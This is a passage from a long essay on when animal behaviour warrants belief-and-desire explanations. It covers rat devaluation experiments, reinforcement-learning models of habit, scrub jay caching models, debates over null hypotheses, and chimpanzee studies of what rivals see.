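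The same choice arises for belief. On the pragmatic reading of the indispensability test, a belief can be a mere summary, and someone who attributes one is wrong only if the behaviour turns out differently. On the evidential reading, a belief must be a hypothetical construct, which MacCorquodale and Meehl thought should be compatible with what is known about the nervous system.

Belief is harder to test than thirst because the effect of a belief on an animal's behavior depends on what the animal wants. An experimenter therefore has to change what a rat wants without changing what it has learned.

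### Learning a maze before there is food in it

Edward Tolman, who introduced the term "intervening variable" into psychology, published an experiment of this kind with Charles Honzik in 1930. Hungry rats ran through a maze with 14 choice points once a day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, and another never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day onwards.

The rats that always found food made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while those that never found any improved only a little. The third group did about as badly as the rats that never found food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, after a single meal at the end of the maze, they made about as few mistakes as the rats that had always found food. They had apparently learned the maze before they had a reason to use what they knew. Psychologists call this latent learning.

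The experiment is strong evidence against the theory that rewards connect a stimulus to a response, since the third group had received no food for ten days. (Even the rats that never found food improved a little, perhaps because getting out of the maze was mildly rewarding.) The experiment is weaker evidence against theories in which animals form habits without reward and a reward only makes them use the habits more vigorously. Hull later moved towards such a theory. But the rats had also practised many wrong turns, so a theory like this has to explain why the food mostly strengthened the right ones.

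### Spoiling the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson designed a more precise test at Cambridge in the early 1980s. Rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind from time to time whatever they did. The experimenters then gave the rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they had eaten one of the two kinds. Some rats learned to dislike the pellets they had earned, and others learned to dislike the free ones. Finally, all the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

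The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they earned by pressing the lever pressed it less than the others. Pressing had been rewarded equally in both groups, so the rule "press the lever according to how well pressing has been rewarded" predicts no difference. The difference makes sense if each rat believed that pressing would get it a certain kind of pellet, which some of them no longer wanted.

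The test produced no pellets. If it had, the rats could have learned from the nasty taste to stop pressing, even if they had no idea beforehand what pressing would bring. The free pellets were needed because an aversion to any food might make a rat less active in the place where it had eaten. Dickinson and his colleagues later trained rats to push a rod one way for one food and the other way for a different food. When a rat had eaten its fill of one food, it pushed less in the direction that produced that food, even though both movements were made at the same rod.

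### When to explain an action by belief and desire

In 1990 Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes drew a general requirement from these experiments. They argued that an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if there is experimental evidence that it results from the rational interaction of a belief that the action causes access to some outcome and a desire for that outcome. They set separate criteria for the belief and the desire.

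According to the chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018), researchers test the desire criterion by changing the value of the outcome. Behavior meets the belief criterion only if the effect of that change depends on the connection between the action and the outcome. Adams and Dickinson's comparison of earned and free pellets tested for this, because only the earned pellets depended on pressing.

Researchers also test for the belief by changing the connection between pressing and pellets. Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes the contingency degradation test, in which the experimenter makes the outcome more likely without the action. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise. If the experimenter then also delivers pellets in 5% of the other seconds, a pellet still follows pressing just as often, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more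 likely. A rat that presses because it believes that pressing gets it pellets should press less.

A rat can meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* (2014), rats given the drug MK-801 pressed the lever less when their food lost its value, but they seemed less sensitive to changes in the connection between pressing and food. One possible explanation is that cues associated with food attracted them to the lever, without any expectation of what pressing would do. Their visits to the food tray also fell when the food lost its value, so a response to value is not enough to show a belief about the action.

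Failing a test is also ambiguous, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give the example of rats that learn to get sugar solution while hungry. If the rats don't work harder for it when thirsty, an experimenter might conclude that they have no desire for it. But rats do change their behaviour when thirsty if they have previously drunk the solution in that state. They apparently have to learn that it is worth having when they are thirsty.

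This was part of their reply to the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff, who had objected that no single experiment can refute a hypothesis and that the criteria neglect how animals live and how they evolved. Heyes and Dickinson agreed about single experiments, but insisted that there must be some conditions under which we give up an intentional explanation. Otherwise, we would have to take seriously the desires of sunflowers that turn towards the light. They also argued that evolution makes the problem harder, because natural selection can make behaviour look rational in an animal's normal surroundings even if no reasoning produces it. Experimenters therefore have to create situations in which the usual behaviour no longer works.

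### The chicks in the looking-glass

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an experiment in which hungry chicks were placed in a runway with a familiar food cup, and a motor moved the cup whenever a chick moved. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated by 20, leaving the chick 10 centimetres farther from the food. It could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could catch it by walking farther than usual.

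| | Successful trials when the whole visible surroundings moved | Successful trials when only the cup moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cup moved twice as far as the chick | 22% | 35% |
| Cup moved half as far as the chick | 94% | 99% |

Each chick had 100 trials over ten days, and many of those in the top row went on chasing the cup away. When Hershberger switched off the motor at the end, all four groups succeeded in at least 96% of trials, so the chicks were able to walk to food. Someone who had seen only those last trials might have said that each chick believed walking towards food would get it there. But if the chicks had believed this, those with the retreating cup should have revised the belief, and most didn't.

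One chick got round the problem by turning to face the wall and sidestepping, without looking at the cup, until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup like the others. Most of the chicks in the group for which only the cup moved also learned to reach the food by going to the tape, but then they got worse. They began turning towards the cup too soon, and some pecked casually at the wall before lunging at the cup.

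Allen and Bekoff suggested that getting food on about 30% of trials might be enough to sustain a chick's belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the example of a pigeon that pecked at a light even though pecking it cancelled the food. When the pigeon eventually stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. They argued that this is irrational, because getting food without pecking led the pigeon to peck again.

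That seems right about the pigeon, but less clearly so about the chicks. They were four days old when training began and had hardly ever walked anywhere, and a well-practised goal-directed action might also survive a sudden reversal, because the reversal conflicts with everything the animal has experienced before. Hershberger thought that a chick chooses what to approach, and that its muscles then work automatically to make the chosen thing loom larger. On this view, the chick may have a goal but no belief about which movements would achieve it. The experiment is good evidence against attributing that belief to most of the chicks, but not against attributing other beliefs to them.

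### From action to habit

Adams also varied how much practice rats had before he made them dislike their food. In an experiment published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after they came to dislike the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 pellets came to dislike them too, but went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked theirs. Their dislike no longer affected what they did when they saw the lever.

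An observer who had seen only the pressing would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently. "It presses because it wants the pellets" correctly predicts what the rats with less practice do when the pellets become unappealing. It fails for the rats with more practice, whose behaviour is better predicted by a rule linking the lever directly to pressing. The indispensability test therefore favours an intentional explanation of pressing early in training and a habit explanation later.

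*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) refers to many replications of this result. However, other experiments show that the amount of training is not the only factor, and that its effect does not always go in the same direction.

- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of after moderate training, which was 16 sessions. They did not do so after limited training of two or eight sessions, or after extended training.
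- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when the lever came out of the wall. The rats were sensitive to the value of the food after one session but had lost this sensitivity within a few more.
- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had just had alcohol pressed less on the alcohol lever after 50 sessions, and still did so after at least 100. Some individual rats became less sensitive with training and others more.

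Part of the explanation may be the schedule on which presses earn food. If food depends on the number of presses, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much, but if food becomes available only after some time has passed, pressing faster gains very little. Dickinson suggested that habits develop when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how fast it works and how much it gets, which happens sooner on the time-based schedule. This would explain some of the differences between experiments, though some later findings do not fit it.

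The evidence for people is weaker. In one well-known experiment, volunteers pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, ate one of the two until they were tired of it, and then could press again. Those who had trained for three days seemed to press by habit, but those who had trained for one day did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people, including attempts to repeat this experiment. Others have also failed to find any effect of the amount of training. Two groups suggested that almost everyone was already acting by habit after the shorter training.

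*The evaluation of devaluation* suggests instead that the devaluation was too weak. Researchers can't compel people to overeat, and some people may be embarrassed to do so or confused about the aim of the task. If the food is still fairly attractive, someone who keeps pressing for it may be acting on a belief and a desire. A study using money instead of food again found no difference between short and long training. Experimenters can check whether rats still eat the pellets, but even then, finding no difference between two groups doesn't prove that a habit has taken over, especially if the groups are small.

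The change in Adams's rats therefore seems real, but it depends on the conditions of training. It also doesn't show that practice destroys a rat's belief about what pressing does. According to *Actions and Habits*, the goal-directed system and the habit system work in parallel and their effects add up. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross reported that overtrained rats became sensitive to the value of their food again when the researchers temporarily inactivated a small part of the prefrontal cortex. Habit was the better explanation of the rats' pressing before the inactivation, but they had evidently kept their belief about what pressing produced.

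### Stored values and models

Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from rewards, describes the difference between habits and goal-directed actions more exactly. A "model-free" learner stores a number for each action, which reflects how well the action has turned out so far. After each press, it adjusts the number a little towards the reward it has just received:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

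Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. (If the action leads on to further choices, the best stored value at the next step counts as part of the reward.) A "model-based" learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and works out the value when it has to choose:

value of pressing = probability that pressing produces a pellet × value of a pellet

The simulations in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* give a pellet a value of 1 before the rats get sick and −1 afterwards. Suppose that pressing always produced a pellet during training. As soon as the rat dislikes the pellets, the model-based value of pressing becomes 1 × −1 = −1, and the rat has a reason not to press at all. The model-free value is still 1, because getting sick in the home cage doesn't update the value of pressing the lever. That value falls gradually during the test, when no pellets arrive. With a learning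 rate of 0.1, it is 0.9 after one press and drops below one half only after seven. *Concepts in Decision Making* (2008) likewise treats an immediate response to devaluation as the mark of the goal-directed system, since the habit system adjusts only after considerable experience without reward.

The rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze also behaved more like a model-based learner. After their first meal there, they improved at nearly every choice point overnight. If a simple model-free learner gets no food for ten days, all its values stay at zero. The first meal then raises only the value of the last turn before the food, the next run raises the value of the turn before that, and so on back through 14 choice points. A learner that credited every move on the way to the food would also credit its wrong turns.

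*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* proposes that a rat that can predict outcomes sometimes relies on stored values because prediction takes time. Early in training, the stored values are unreliable, so prediction is worth the time. After long practice, they are usually right, and predicting would slow the rat down for little gain. A habit can therefore be useful, although it goes wrong when something changes away from the lever.

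Stored values can explain more behaviour than lever pressing. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) uses a model learner that attaches values to situations as well as to actions. The model reproduced the main patterns in one planning experiment with orangutans and bonobos and another with ravens. The paper concludes only that we can't rule out associative learning in such studies. That caution is appropriate, because the model matched existing results and hasn't yet predicted new ones, and the animals may be doing something else.

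### A learner in between

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a third kind of learner in 1993. It stores predictions about where it will end up, called a successor representation, and it stores what each place is worth separately. For each action, it keeps a number for every place it may visit later:

M(action, place) = the average of Σ γ^t × [1 if it is in that place t steps after arriving, otherwise 0]

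value of an action = Σ M(action, place) × value of the place

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to places that take longer to reach. This learner stores where it tends to end up after each choice, but not what each step leads to.

Suppose a maze has a junction where the left arm leads to sugar, worth 10, and the right arm leads to grain, worth 5. The arms are one step before the food, so with γ at 0.9 each choice has an M of 0.9 for the box at the end of its arm. The value of turning left is 0.9 × 10, or 9, and the value of turning right is 4.5. If the rat eats the sugar in its home cage and gets sick, the value of sugar falls to 0 or below. The value of turning left falls with it, so the rat turns right on its next visit.

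Suppose the sugar is still good, but the experimenter swaps the boxes. She then puts the rat down in each arm beyond the junction, and it finds the sugar at the end of the right arm. A model-based learner can combine this with its knowledge that turning right leads to the right arm, and turn right. The successor learner has not made a choice at the junction since the swap, so its numbers for that choice are unchanged, and it turns left.

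| What the rat stores | Choice after sugar makes it sick elsewhere | Choice after the boxes swap places |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each action | left (mistake) | left (mistake) |
| Where each action ends up, and the value of each place | right | left (mistake) |
| What each step leads to, and the value of each place | right | right |

The successor learner can do what Tolman and Honzik's rats did, since it can learn where its choices lead before there is any food. It also passes Adams and Dickinson's test, because its prediction connects pressing with one kind of pellet and not with the free ones. If the experimenter breaks the connection between pressing and pellets, it learns this from experience and presses less often. So it seems to meet both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria without having a full model of its surroundings.

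One response is to require an animal to combine facts that it learned separately, as the test with the swapped boxes does. This would be a good test of whether a rat has something like a map, but it seems too strict as a test for belief. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people also adjust better to changes in what an outcome is worth than to changes in what leads to it. If people sometimes choose using stored predictions of where they will end up, it would be strange to deny that those choices depend on what they believe.

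A critic may prefer to drop the words "belief" and "desire". *GOALIATH* (2021), which presents a theory of goal-directed behaviour, criticises even Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for including unnecessary theory. The description of the successor learner does predict more than "it believes that turning left leads to sugar", because it also predicts the mistake after the swap. But it includes a state that predicts sugar, is wrong if there is no sugar, and affects what the rat does according to how much the rat wants sugar. The description therefore looks more like an account of how the rat has the belief than a rival explanation. A stored value of 9 for turning left is different, because it could stand for either sugar that the rat likes or a larger amount of grain.

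The successor learner is thus a reason to attribute narrower beliefs. It believes that turning left leads to sugar, but it doesn't hold the separate beliefs that turning left leads to the left arm and that the left arm leads to sugar, since it never combines two such facts. Before the boxes are swapped, a rat with the single belief would run the maze the same way as a rat with the two separate beliefs.

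## The jay and the choice of default hypothesis

Western scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. Researchers can therefore ask what a jay remembers about something it did itself, and whether that memory is a belief. The jay has also become a test case for how to choose between hypotheses, because two very different accounts of how it decides where to hide food fit the experiments about equally well.

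### What, where and when

Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, gave jays peanuts, which keep, and wax worms, which the birds prefer but which rot. A jay hid one food in one half of a sand-filled ice-cube tray while a clear cover blocked the other. After 120 hours it hid the other food in the other half, and four hours later it could search the whole tray, so the worms were either 4 or 124 hours old. Lego bricks around each tray made it look different from the others.

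In training, one group of birds found that worms hidden 124 hours earlier had rotted. A second group always found fresh worms, because the experimenters replaced the old ones, and a third found that the old worms were gone. Before the final tests the experimenters removed all the food and changed the sand, so the birds could not use sight or smell to decide where to search.

| What the birds had learned about old worms | Searched the worm side first after 4 hours | Searched the worm side first after 124 hours |
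|---|---|---|
| They rot | 80% | 0% |
| They stay fresh | 100% | 100% |
| They disappear | 100% | 71% |

The second group shows that jays don't simply forget worms faster than peanuts. The groups were small, though. Six of the 23 birds failed to hide both foods in the tests, which left only five in the first group.

In both tests, the right side for a bird that knew worms rot was also the one where it had hidden food more recently, so a bird could have succeeded by learning to search there, without knowing how old the worms were. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, later experiments ruled this out by varying whether the birds hid the worms before or after the peanuts. *Why might animals remember?* adds that jays can learn to search for worms after a long interval but not a short one, a pattern that a fading memory alone would not produce.

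### The case for belief and desire

In an experiment from 1999, which Voudouris describes, jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places and ate their fill of one. They then searched mainly where they had hidden the other food, even if the experimenters had secretly removed it. This resembles the devaluation test that Dickinson gave his rats, in that only what the birds wanted had changed.

Clayton, Dickinson and Nathan Emery argued in 2006 that beliefs and desires best explain the jays' behavior. On this account, a jay wants worms and believes there are some on the left, but also believes that worms this old are inedible, so it searches for peanuts on the right. Changing any of these beliefs or desires should change where it searches.

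The best support for this argument comes from a 2003 experiment. Jays hid peanuts and crickets in a new tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days they searched the first two trays and found that the crickets had rotted after three days, although crickets of that age had been fresh in earlier experiments. On the sixth day they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts. They had hidden those crickets before they learned how quickly crickets could rot, so they seem to have combined their memory of hiding them with what they learned afterward.

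Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The prospective cognition of food caching and recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, extended the case from searching for food to hiding it. Jays hide less of a food if they keep finding it rotten or stolen, even when the bad result comes too long after hiding to punish it directly. They also protect their stores if another bird has watched them. Clayton and colleagues took this to suggest a form of mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future. This is a stronger claim than that jays have beliefs and desires, and it is the one that computer models later challenged.

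### Two simulated jays

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, asked whether simpler learning could produce the same behaviour. They programmed the procedures of 28 published experiments, ran simulated jays through them, and compared the results with 1,568 numbers from the original papers. Their two main models share a hunger module and a memory module and differ only in how the bird decides where to hide food.

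The hunger module has a stomach level and a hunger level for each food. Eating fills the stomach. Hunger falls while the stomach contains food and rises again once it is empty.

The memory module links what the bird hid to the look and position of the tray. As the link ages, it moves through seven layers of simulated neurons, from the first, which holds links less than a day old, to the last, which holds those of 15 days or more. When the bird sees the tray again, the link reactivates "worm" in whichever layer it has reached, which gives the bird the kind of food, the place and the approximate age. The model also stores how fresh it expects each food to be at each age. After each find, it corrects this number with the rule a model-free learner uses to update its stored values, with freshness (1 for good food, 0 for rotten food) in place of reward.

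Suppose the simulated bird starts with a value of 1 for three-day-old crickets, meaning it expects them to be fresh, and the learning rate is 0.5. The rotten crickets lower the value to 0.5 on the fourth day and 0.25 on the fifth. On the sixth day the third tray reactivates "cricket, three days old", and the low value makes the bird less likely to search there. The value for peanuts is still 1. The model can combine the old memory with the new lesson because it stores them separately.

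In the Plastic Caching Model, the bird has a weight for each pairing of a food with a tray, and a higher weight makes it more likely to hide that food there. The weight changes when the bird returns to the tray:

if the food is fresh: new weight = old weight + a × appetite for the food × (1 − old weight)

if the food is rotten or gone: new weight = old weight − b × old weight

In one of the experiments, eight jays could hide worms in tray A while a cover closed tray B. The next day the experimenters uncovered B, and for half the birds they had moved the worms from A to B. After two rounds, those birds preferred to hide worms in B, while the others still preferred A. If the weight for A starts at 0.5 and b is 0.2, one failed search of A per round lowers it to 0.4 and then 0.32. If a is also 0.2 and the bird's appetite is at its maximum of 1, one successful search of A per round raises the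 weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.68.

The loss of the worms can change the weight behind a decision made the day before, because seeing the tray reactivates the memory of hiding worms there, and that memory determines which weight changes. This answers the argument that the delay was too long for ordinary learning. In the model, a food's weight also slowly rises in any place where the bird is very hungry for it. This rule covers an experiment in which jays spent some mornings in a room without breakfast and later, given food in the evening, hid more of it in that room. In the model, the birds' past hunger in the room is enough to produce this behavior, though it looks like planning for breakfast.

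The Planning-By-Replay Model keeps a list of the trays the bird has seen, how hungry it was and what it found. Before hiding food, the bird compares the last three entries with earlier stretches of the list and replays up to six entries from the point that matches best. Fresh food in the replay makes it more willing to use that tray, and rotten or missing food makes it less willing. A bird that lost its worms from A would replay finding the tray empty and choose somewhere else.

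### How well the models fit

Brea and colleagues removed parts of the models to see which experiments needed them. Five experiments on satiety needed only the hunger module. Eleven on memory also needed the memory module, and eleven on planning needed either adjustable weights or replay as well. (The remaining experiment was a control.)

They ran simulations with as many birds as the real experiments and checked whether the key statistical tests gave the same result, significant or not, as in the original. The Plastic Caching Model matched the original results in roughly half the simulations (48–55%). With ten times as many birds, it matched them in 85–90%. Replay did no better by this measure, and the models' overall fit to the data was about equal.

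The agreement is less impressive than these figures suggest, because Brea and colleagues fitted the models separately to nearly every experiment. The largest model has 45 parameters, each with two fitted numbers, while the experiments supplied between 5 and 212 results each. Many of the parameters concern foods that a given experiment didn't include, but the rest still leave a lot of freedom to fit the results. When one set of values had to cover all 28 experiments, the models missed much of the variation between them, which may reflect the seasons or other unrecorded factors. The results show that simple learning could have produced each experiment's findings, but they are weaker evidence that the same simulated jay could have produced them all.

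Replay has the same weakness. Brea and colleagues add that they have not found a simple way for neurons to carry out the replay and planning. That might be a reason to doubt that jays do it, but it may also just reflect how little anyone knows about the jay's brain.

### Belief or a richer memory

The simulated jays' memories do much of what we would expect beliefs to do, although Brea and colleagues call the birds in the Plastic Caching Model "memory-augmented stimulus-response machines", which sounds like a denial that the birds have beliefs. Both models store what the bird hid, where and how long ago, and neither would fit the experiments on searching without this memory. A simulated jay's memory of worms in the left half of a tray is false if someone has taken the worms. The memory makes the bird more likely to search there if the worms should still be good, but it has little effect if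 they should have rotted. Hunger also affects the choice.

The belief attribution also fits several ways of storing the memory. A link's age could be stored as the layer it has reached, the number of neurons that respond, or something like a time stamp. *Remembering the “when”* simulates memories of this general kind with about 20,000 acts of hiding three foods at 1,000 places. "The jay believes it hid worms there five days ago" predicts the same searches for each of these mechanisms.

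The two sides mainly disagree about whether jays also have episodic memory, which in people includes the experience of reliving a past event. Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' memory "episodic-like" because behaviour can't show whether a bird has that experience. Brea and colleagues accept this name for the memory module, but deny that the module amounts to mental time travel. A person can believe there is milk in the fridge without remembering putting it there, so jays could have beliefs even if they never relive anything.

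The models do differ on one possible belief, which is about the tray rather than the food in it. In the Plastic Caching Model, theft and rot both lower the same weight, so a low weight for worms in tray A doesn't stand for either one in particular, just as the rat's stored value of 9 for turning left could stand for several different rewards. In the replay model, the list records that the tray was empty, so the bird has something closer to a belief that food disappears from A.

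The equations suggest a way to test this. Suppose a jay loses its worms from A and then gets peanuts to hide. In the Plastic Caching Model, only the weight for worms has fallen, so the loss doesn't make the bird less likely to hide peanuts there. In the replay model, a theft counts against hiding any food in A, as it should for a bird that believes thieves visit the tray. If jays hid fewer peanuts there, this would favour the replay model, although the Plastic Caching Model could also explain the result if it had a general weight for each tray. Brea and colleagues propose their own experiment to distinguish the models and expect it to need only a moderate number of birds.

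Jays hide food again after another bird has watched them. In Elske van der Vaart's model, stress and imperfect memory account for the extra hiding, so the jay doesn't need to anticipate a theft. But she told Audubon that "a model can never prove that something is as simple as it looks".

### Attempts to repeat the findings

There is little evidence from repeated experiments. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, report a study from 2013 and 2014 with pine nuts, worms and delays of 4 and 76 hours. They added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. In the original design, a bird that avoided one food had only the other to search for. With the added trays, a bird that had forgotten where its worms were should spread its searches over all four.

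Only four of the eleven birds completed both tests. After four hours, all four searched the worm tray first, which would happen by chance one time in 256. After 76 hours, one went first to the pine nuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays, as expected if they had forgotten. Over the whole session after the long delay, the birds searched the nut tray most, as in the earlier work, but this change in preference was not statistically significant.

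Worsfold and colleagues also separated precise pokes of the beak from broad sweeps. The split of pokes between the trays changed significantly with the delay (p = 0.008). The share of searches that hit a cell where the bird had hidden food fell from 54% to 24% in the worm tray and rose from 40% to 59% in the nut tray. Forgetting doesn't explain why birds would become more accurate about the nuts, but this pattern fell just short of significance. Worsfold and colleagues think their results add confidence to the earlier findings. The results add a little, but one favourable result among many comparisons on four birds is weak support, and the work came from the same laboratory as the original.

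The evidence for planning is more doubtful. A 2021 study of six Canada jays found no sign of it in a version of the breakfast experiment. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few, since their simulated jays often missed significance in samples of that size even though the effect was built into them. Also in 2021, Piero Amodio, working with Brea, Clayton and others, tested whether Eurasian jays were planning or just tended to hide food where it had been scarce. The birds spread their food fairly evenly between the places, which neither hypothesis predicted. If small experiments often miss real effects, one failure is weak evidence against planning, but a long run of successes with small samples also raises the possibility that some failures went unpublished.

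### Who has to prove what

Brea and colleagues conclude that planning by mental time travel isn't necessary to explain the experiments. This follows from their results, but it also follows that adjustable weights aren't necessary, because replay fits about as well. We need another reason to prefer the weights, and the usual one is that the simpler hypothesis is the default and must be refuted before we adopt a more complex one.

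This way of thinking borrows from statistics. A researcher tests a null hypothesis, usually that some treatment has no effect, and rejects it only if the results would be unlikely if it were true. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and keeping a false one is a type II error. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, note that researchers usually accept a type I error rate of 5% or less but a type II error rate of about 20%. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the method, compared balancing the two errors to deciding how many judges must agree to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or free the guilty depends on the consequences.

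In research on animals, the null hypothesis is usually that the animal lacks the ability in question. Bausman and Halina object that a simple theory about an animal's mind is often only a "pseudo-null". In the 1998 experiment, the null was that the birds' training made no difference. Clayton and Dickinson assigned the birds to groups at random, so they could calculate that luck alone would produce such different searches less than one time in a hundred. The Plastic Caching Model, by contrast, is a detailed theory of hunger, memory and learning. It is not a hypothesis of no effect, and failing to refute it doesn't make it the best explanation.

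Bausman and Halina want researchers to compare rival theories on equal terms and defend any preference for simplicity openly. They don't claim that simple theories are false or that simplicity never counts. One defence of simplicity is that associative learning must be more probable than associative learning plus mental time travel, since two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Voudouris cites the philosopher Tobias Starzak's reply that the hypothesis that a jay has both abilities competes with the hypothesis that it has associative learning but lacks mental time travel, and logic doesn't determine which of these is more probable.

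Another defence is that wrongly crediting animals with human abilities is the worse mistake. Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, reply that wrongly denying animals such abilities is also a mistake, which they call anthropectomy. They pose a dilemma about type II errors. If a type II error is only a failure to reject a false null, it involves no false claim, so it may well be the milder error. But that doesn't tell us which hypothesis should be the null. Textbooks advise choosing the dull outcome, but people disagree about which outcome that is, since some would be amazed to learn that apes read minds and others would be amazed if apes lacked all our psychological abilities. If a type II error instead means accepting a false null, then both types of error involve false claims, and neither is worse simply for being false.

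A sceptic can reply that she is only withholding judgement, not denying anything. Andrews and Huss respond that prominent sceptics do make denials. They quote a 2008 paper, co-written by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, according to which the human "good trick" of symbolic thought evolved only in our lineage. This is a fair criticism of those sceptics, but it doesn't apply to anyone who stops at "not shown", or to Brea and colleagues, who say that mental time travel is unnecessary to explain the data, not that jays lack it. In a longer article, *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014), Andrews and Huss attribute the bias to misuse of the statistical method, not to the method itself.

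Mikhalevich (2015), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that current practice leads researchers to underestimate animals. She proposes keeping the null hypothesis but choosing the one with the best evidence instead of the simplest one, which would preserve the method's control over errors while using what is already known. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, doubts that evidence can settle the choice, because experiments on animals usually fit several interpretations about equally well. He writes that Morgan's canon produces unjustified verdicts, "but empiricism gives rise to deadlocked juries".

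The best-supported hypothesis about how jays search is that they remember what they hid, where and roughly when, so on Mikhalevich's proposal a critic who thinks they rely on something less would now have to produce the evidence. For hiding, the two models fit about equally well, so there is no best-supported hypothesis to make the default. Byrne (2021), in *In Defense of Fishing*, suggests that researchers can sometimes avoid choosing a null by collecting more and better observations before they design a test. Brea and colleagues similarly ask for a record of when each jay took each action, which would let them fit their models to the behaviour itself instead of to published averages.

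## The chimpanzee and the counting of parameters

The two models of the jay fit the experiments about equally well, so the choice between them depended on what counts as simple and how much weight to give simplicity. Elliott Sober has proposed an answer to both questions for a dispute about whether chimpanzees know what other chimpanzees see. He scores each hypothesis by how well it fits the data, then subtracts a point for every parameter that has to be estimated from the data.

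That dispute involves both the beliefs we attribute to a chimpanzee and the mental states it may attribute to others. We might say that a chimpanzee believes there is a banana behind a barrier. If we say it believes that its rival hasn't seen the banana, we also imply that it can attribute mental states to its rival. Researchers call this ability mindreading. A chimpanzee could have many beliefs about bananas, barriers and the movements of other chimpanzees without being a mindreader.

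The main alternative to mindreading is behaviour-reading. According to a definition by the philosopher Robert Lurz, which the Brains Blog quotes, a behaviour-reader has no mental concepts and anticipates what others will do from what it knows about how their behaviour depends on the observable surroundings. It therefore has beliefs too, and both sides accept that chimpanzees have some. Since both explanations are intentional, the indispensability test applies here in a modified form. We have to ask whether beliefs about minds explain a chimpanzee's behaviour better than beliefs about bodies and barriers alone.

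### Competing for fruit

A dominant chimpanzee will take almost any food it can see, so a subordinate does best to go for food the dominant can't see. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. In the most important trials, both animals could see one piece, and a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinate had a small head start, so it had to choose before it could see where the dominant was going. The nine subordinates, tested in 27 pairs, went for the hidden piece much more often than the visible one. When the barrier was transparent, they showed no preference for the food beside it.

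Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, asked whether subordinates also keep track of what a dominant saw earlier. This time there was one piece of fruit, always on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. In some trials the dominant watched through a gap under its door as an experimenter hid the fruit, and in others its door was shut. In a third set of trials the dominant watched the experimenter hide the fruit, but the experimenter then closed its door and moved the fruit to the other barrier. The subordinate saw everything, including whether the dominant's door was open.

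Each of 33 pairs had 16 trials. The subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant had not seen where it was hidden than when the dominant had, and more when the dominant had not seen the fruit moved than when the dominant had. In each comparison, eight of the nine subordinates did better when the dominant lacked the information, and one did equally well either way. If the dominant's view made no difference, all eight would do better in that condition by chance about one time in 256. The subordinates did not improve over the four sessions, so they probably didn't learn to do this during the experiment.

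Subordinates still went for the fruit when the dominant had watched it being hidden but missed it being moved, which counts against the simpler explanation that a dominant looks intimidating while it watches someone hide food. A dominant's stare also does not seem to mark a particular place as its own. Hare and colleagues had tested this in their earlier study by hiding food so that only the dominant could see it. The subordinates chose at random, so the dominant's looking seemed neither to repel nor to attract them.

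In another experiment, the dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and on half the trials the experimenters then replaced that dominant with one that had seen nothing. Seven of the eight subordinates got more fruit when they faced the newcomer, and the eighth did equally well in both conditions. Subordinates therefore seem to remember for at least 90 seconds which individual saw what.

In the last experiment, the dominant had seen an experimenter hide only one of two pieces of food, but subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other. Hare and colleagues attribute this to a new tactic, in which dominants followed the subordinate to whichever barrier it chose, so its choice made no difference. That is plausible, but the dominants did this in only 34% of trials, and the explanation came after the result.

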